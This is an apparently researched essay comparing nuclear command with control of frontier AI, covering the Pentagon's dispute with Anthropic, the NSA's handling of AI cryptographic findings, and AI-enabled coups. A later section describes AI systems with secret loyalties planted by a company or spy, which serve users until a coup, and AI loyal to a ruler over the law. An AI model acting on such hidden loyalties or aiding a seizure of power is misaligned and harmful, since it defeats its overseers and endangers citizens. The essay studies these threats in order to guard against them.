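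The Next Web reported in November that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes September's White House accord with AI companies as mainly self-regulation. Guterres had warned that same month that isolated pauses nobody can verify would not be enough, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

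The NPT became possible when the two strongest nuclear powers both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be. The United States and China discussed distillation in July and nuclear risks in November, but they can discuss both without deciding what they would offer countries that have no frontier AI.

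## Who commands: companies, governments and systems that act on their own

A treaty on AI would need governments that could make commitments about the AI in their countries. The American government can promise to limit its warheads because it owns all of them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. Private companies have always done much of the work, but on the government's terms. DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar. When DuPont left in 1946, the government kept the reactors and the plutonium, and General Electric took over running the site.

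The day after the attack on Nagasaki, President Truman reserved for himself the decision to use the bomb. Later presidents kept this authority, although Eisenhower secretly let some commanders act without him in an emergency. To order a launch today, a president identifies himself with a code, military headquarters send out a short coded message, and crews in silos, submarines and bombers carry it out. Part of this chain is automatic. Horowitz explains that somebody had to activate the American emergency message system, which then delivered the launch order to commanders in the field by itself.

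Companies build and sell the most capable AI, and the path from authority to action looks quite different.

| | American nuclear weapon | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The federal government | A company |
| Who may order its use | The president | Any customer, within limits the company sets |
| Who passes the order on | Military officers | Usually nobody |
| Who carries it out | Missile, submarine and bomber crews | The model |
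| Who can refuse | Anyone in the chain, at great personal risk | The company, by training the model to refuse or by closing an account |

One model may work for a hospital, an army and a schoolchild at the same time, under priorities that the company sets when it trains the model. This is why Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, want the AI cartel they propose to include companies as well as governments, whereas missile manufacturers did not have to sign New START.

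### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly what the department did with the model.

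That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

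Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because the appeals court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk.

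Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. In the meantime, the department may continue to exclude Claude.

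The appeals court's main argument would make little sense for a warhead. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in the department's systems. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government can keep a warhead in service for decades, and the company that made its parts has no say in where it goes. An AI model is out of date within months, so an army that wants the best one has to keep going back to the supplier. If Anthropic left, the department would lose access to its future models, whereas DuPont left the plant behind when it withdrew from Hanford.

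The government's side has a good argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a general should not have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier approves. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic itself accepted that military decisions belong to the department and offered to help it move to another supplier.

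But the department wanted more than its undisputed freedom to buy elsewhere. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This matters because companies can limit a government's use of AI only if they can afford to refuse its demands. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its refusal may also have prevented little, since Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

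Solving alignment would settle only part of this dispute. It would remove the concern of one of the judges in the majority, who worried at a hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. It would also remove Anthropic's argument that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But the company's objection to surveillance would largely remain, because it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a perfectly reliable system would make these even easier.

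The department would also have a new reason to worry about whose instructions the model put first. If the supplier had priority, a perfectly aligned model would refuse a general whenever their instructions conflicted, while if the general had priority, the supplier's limits would have no effect. Because today's models are unreliable, both sides can still have some hope of getting their way.

### The cryptographic discoveries

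In the other case, companies had findings that the government wanted kept secret. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

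The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had been discussing the cryptography research with the companies since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that the administration asked the companies to pause it. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team in close contact with the agency.

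Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. According to a Reuters report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, Google's has been nearly at a standstill since November, and OpenAI's is also paused. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

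The government had to ask because it did not own the discovery. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. American law has no such rule for code-breaking. When university researchers began publishing strong ciphers in the 1970s, the NSA had to settle for a voluntary scheme in which they could show it their papers first. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was in a similar position in December 2026. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him calling on the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House accord, which is an appeal no official has to make to the people who look after America's plutonium.

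The NSA may soon have firmer powers. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and limit what commercial users can do. According to Faisal, the agency would also see any important findings first. VandeHei says the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the government has more control over frontier AI than published rules suggest, but outsiders cannot judge whether it uses that control well.

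Even with such rules, AI would be harder to command than fissile material. The mathematical skill that lets a model find flaws in a cipher is also one that engineers and scientists pay for. The NSA also has no authority over laboratories in China. Solving alignment would not have prevented the discoveries, because the researchers were deliberately testing what their models could do. Until the companies reported the discoveries, a few employees decided who would learn about weaknesses in systems that most of the world relies on. They told their government, but others in their position might have sold the findings or used them.

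### Whether AI decides for itself

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is the first technology that can make decisions by itself. He calls it an agent rather than a tool because it can choose a target and invent a better bomb, which an atom bomb cannot do.

The Soviet Perimeter system is a counterexample. Accounts of it differ, and some experts doubt that it was ever fully deployed. According to most accounts, Horowitz writes, Perimeter would try to reach the General Staff if it detected signs of a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to retaliate. In 2022 North Korea announced a similar policy, quoted in Rehman's Modern War Institute article, under which a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. Some American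 analysts want the United States to build an AI version of Perimeter.

Perimeter shows that a state can let a machine take part in a nuclear decision without any AI. But its designers had already decided which signs would count as an attack and what would happen next, and the machine checked whether those conditions held. Someone can give an AI agent an aim, such as "find out who is organising the strike", and it can work out steps that nobody wrote down. Finding the cryptographic weaknesses is an example, because no one could have programmed a model to look for flaws that no one knew about.

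But Harari's claim combines two kinds of decision. An AI system may choose its own goals, or it may choose how to achieve someone else's. Solving alignment rules out the first kind but makes the second much more common, because people delegate more decisions to systems they trust. With aligned AI, the political danger comes from systems that make many decisions on behalf of a few people.

The usual safeguard is to keep "a human in the loop", which the United States adopted as policy for nuclear weapons in 2022. Rehman cites Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, who complains that governments rarely define the phrase. It may mean that a human only has to give the final order, or that a human must also assess the warning that leads to it. If an AI system classifies a warning as a missile attack and recommends a response, and the president has four minutes to decide, he still makes the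 decision legally but can contribute little to it.

### Petrov and the reduction of error

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have caught the mistake, but they would have had only minutes.

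The Petrov case is weaker evidence against aligned AI than it seems, though people often cite it as proof that a human must stay in charge. Soviet leaders did not want to start a nuclear war over a false alarm, so Petrov did what they would have wanted. An aligned system with the same information and doubts would do so too, and it might do better than a tired officer in the middle of the night.

Suppose satellites raise a false alarm once every ten years and the officer on duty recognises 95 per cent of them as false. A false alarm then reaches the leadership once every 200 years on average. If AI cut false alarms to one every 1,000 years, a government could remove the officer and its leaders would still receive fewer of them. Keeping him would be safer still, because a false alarm would reach them only once every 20,000 years if he stayed as alert as before, or once every 2,000 years if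 trust in the machine made him miss half of them.

Nobody could confirm the figure of one in 1,000 years. Horowitz notes that there is no large record of nuclear attacks for a system to learn from, so developers would have to train it on simulations. Even an aligned system can misjudge a situation its training did not cover, and an enemy may feed it false signals. Horowitz also doubts that most armed forces would want full automation, because they test their equipment strictly and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. His reasoning is convincing for nuclear launch, where automation would take a choice away from the leader, but it does not apply to police work or administration, where automation would carry out more of the leader's choices.

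### Rulers who need people

Unlike Petrov, a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd goes against his leaders' wishes. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. An AI system aligned to them would have stormed the Russian parliament building, but special forces refused to, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Rulers have always had to consider that people may refuse their orders. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to stop the count, police to arrest his opponents and technicians to block the news. Any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. This restraint often fails. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, he went to prison and other units obeyed. But a ruler cannot be sure in advance how many people will refuse as Xu did, and that uncertainty can deter him from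 giving the order.

Replacing people with AI could weaken the restraint quickly. Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.6 per cent. If obedient AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 60 per cent. Real officials watch their colleagues, so their choices are not independent, and the true figures could be higher or lower. Copies of one AI model would not act independently either. They would all refuse an order or all obey it, so it would matter a great deal who sets the model's instructions.

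In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A head of government might fill the army and civil service with AI that is loyal to him instead of to the law. The head of a company, or a foreign spy, might build a secret loyalty into systems that the government buys. These systems would serve their official users faithfully until the coup. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers.

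None of these plans requires misaligned AI, and solving alignment would make each of them more reliable. An AI with a secret loyalty would be perfectly aligned to a principal the buyer does not know about. Nuclear contractors have no similar opportunity, since a company could hardly hide a second chain of command in a warhead.

The plotters would still need some people to replace broken chips, run power stations and use physical force, even if an AI system could read every letter in the country. AI would probably replace analysts, censors and clerks first, and soldiers and police later, as armed drones and robots improved. A ruler would therefore depend on soldiers and police for some time after he stopped depending on officials, and these forces might use that time to demand a share of power or take it for themselves.

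### Power abroad and power at home

Nuclear weapons have concentrated power too. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that these weapons took the decision to go to war away from Congress and the public, because a president can use them to kill millions of people without asking either. The system also discourages officers from refusing orders. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked, while training to launch missiles, how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

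State ownership put nuclear weapons under public authority, but in practice one person came to control them, which matters for proposals that the government take over frontier AI as it took over the bomb. American democracy could survive this concentration of power because the weapons are directed at other countries. A president cannot use a missile to collect taxes, win a court case or find out who leaked a document. Nuclear-armed governments have been voted out of office, and the Soviet Union collapsed despite its arsenal.

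A government could use AI for all of those tasks. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and a large network of informants to watch 16 million people, and they still could not listen to everybody. Suppose each of those 16 million people wrote and spoke 20,000 words a day, phones recorded every word, and AI could read a million words for ten cents. Reading everything would cost $32,000 a day, or about $12 million a year. Storing the words and acting on them would cost more, but a government would no longer need to employ one citizen in every 180 to watch the rest.

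Private ownership therefore has an advantage for AI that it would not have had for the bomb, because a company that owns the AI may be able to refuse to spy on citizens for the state. But the company's leaders could abuse the same systems, and nobody elected them. Giving the government all the AI would remove the danger from companies but would put armed force, surveillance and a tireless AI civil service under one authority. Leaving it all with a single dominant company would be no better. Having several companies under laws that courts enforce seems safer than either, although the dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a government can press a company that refuses its demands.

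### Laws and multiple approvers

Developers could train AI to obey the law even when its user does not. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues for this and warns that AI agents loyal to their principals but indifferent to the law would be "AI henchmen". Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and AI might do so more reliably because it has no family to threaten. A civil service staffed by such systems could be harder to corrupt than one staffed by people.

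Law-following AI, like a built-in rule about other countries' sovereignty, works only if the law ranks above the president or company that gives the daily orders, and neither can retrain the system alone. The law may also be bad or fail to cover the case. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all *lawful* uses, so an AI that only obeyed the law would not have settled that dispute. Legislatures wrote most surveillance law when a person still had to read the files. Rulers can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws by itself. After that, an official who obeyed the law would have served him. Law-following AI would help most against a sudden coup, which breaks laws openly, and least against a leader who gains power gradually, by legal steps.

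Requiring several people to approve important instructions would cover some of the remaining cases. Cryptographers can split a digital key so that, for example, any five of seven holders can use it together but four cannot. A country could require such a key for changes to the rules of its military and police AI, and divide it among officials from the courts, the legislature and different parties. If each holder had an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse, the chance that at least five would agree would be less than one in 200. Legitimate changes would still pass 99.6 per cent of the time if each holder had an independent 95 per cent chance of being available and willing.

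Those figures apply only if the holders decide independently. If the president appointed all seven, or could dismiss them, the chance of abuse might be close to that of a single holder. The rule would also have to cover every powerful system the government had, including any it bought from companies or ran in secret.

American presidents have kept the sole power to launch nuclear weapons largely because missiles can arrive within half an hour, which leaves no time to assemble a committee. Some military uses of AI, such as defence against a cyberattack, may be just as urgent, and the people who approve them would have to agree on the rules in advance. But a government can wait a week for seven people to approve a plan to monitor its citizens, replace its police with machines or change what its AI will refuse to do.
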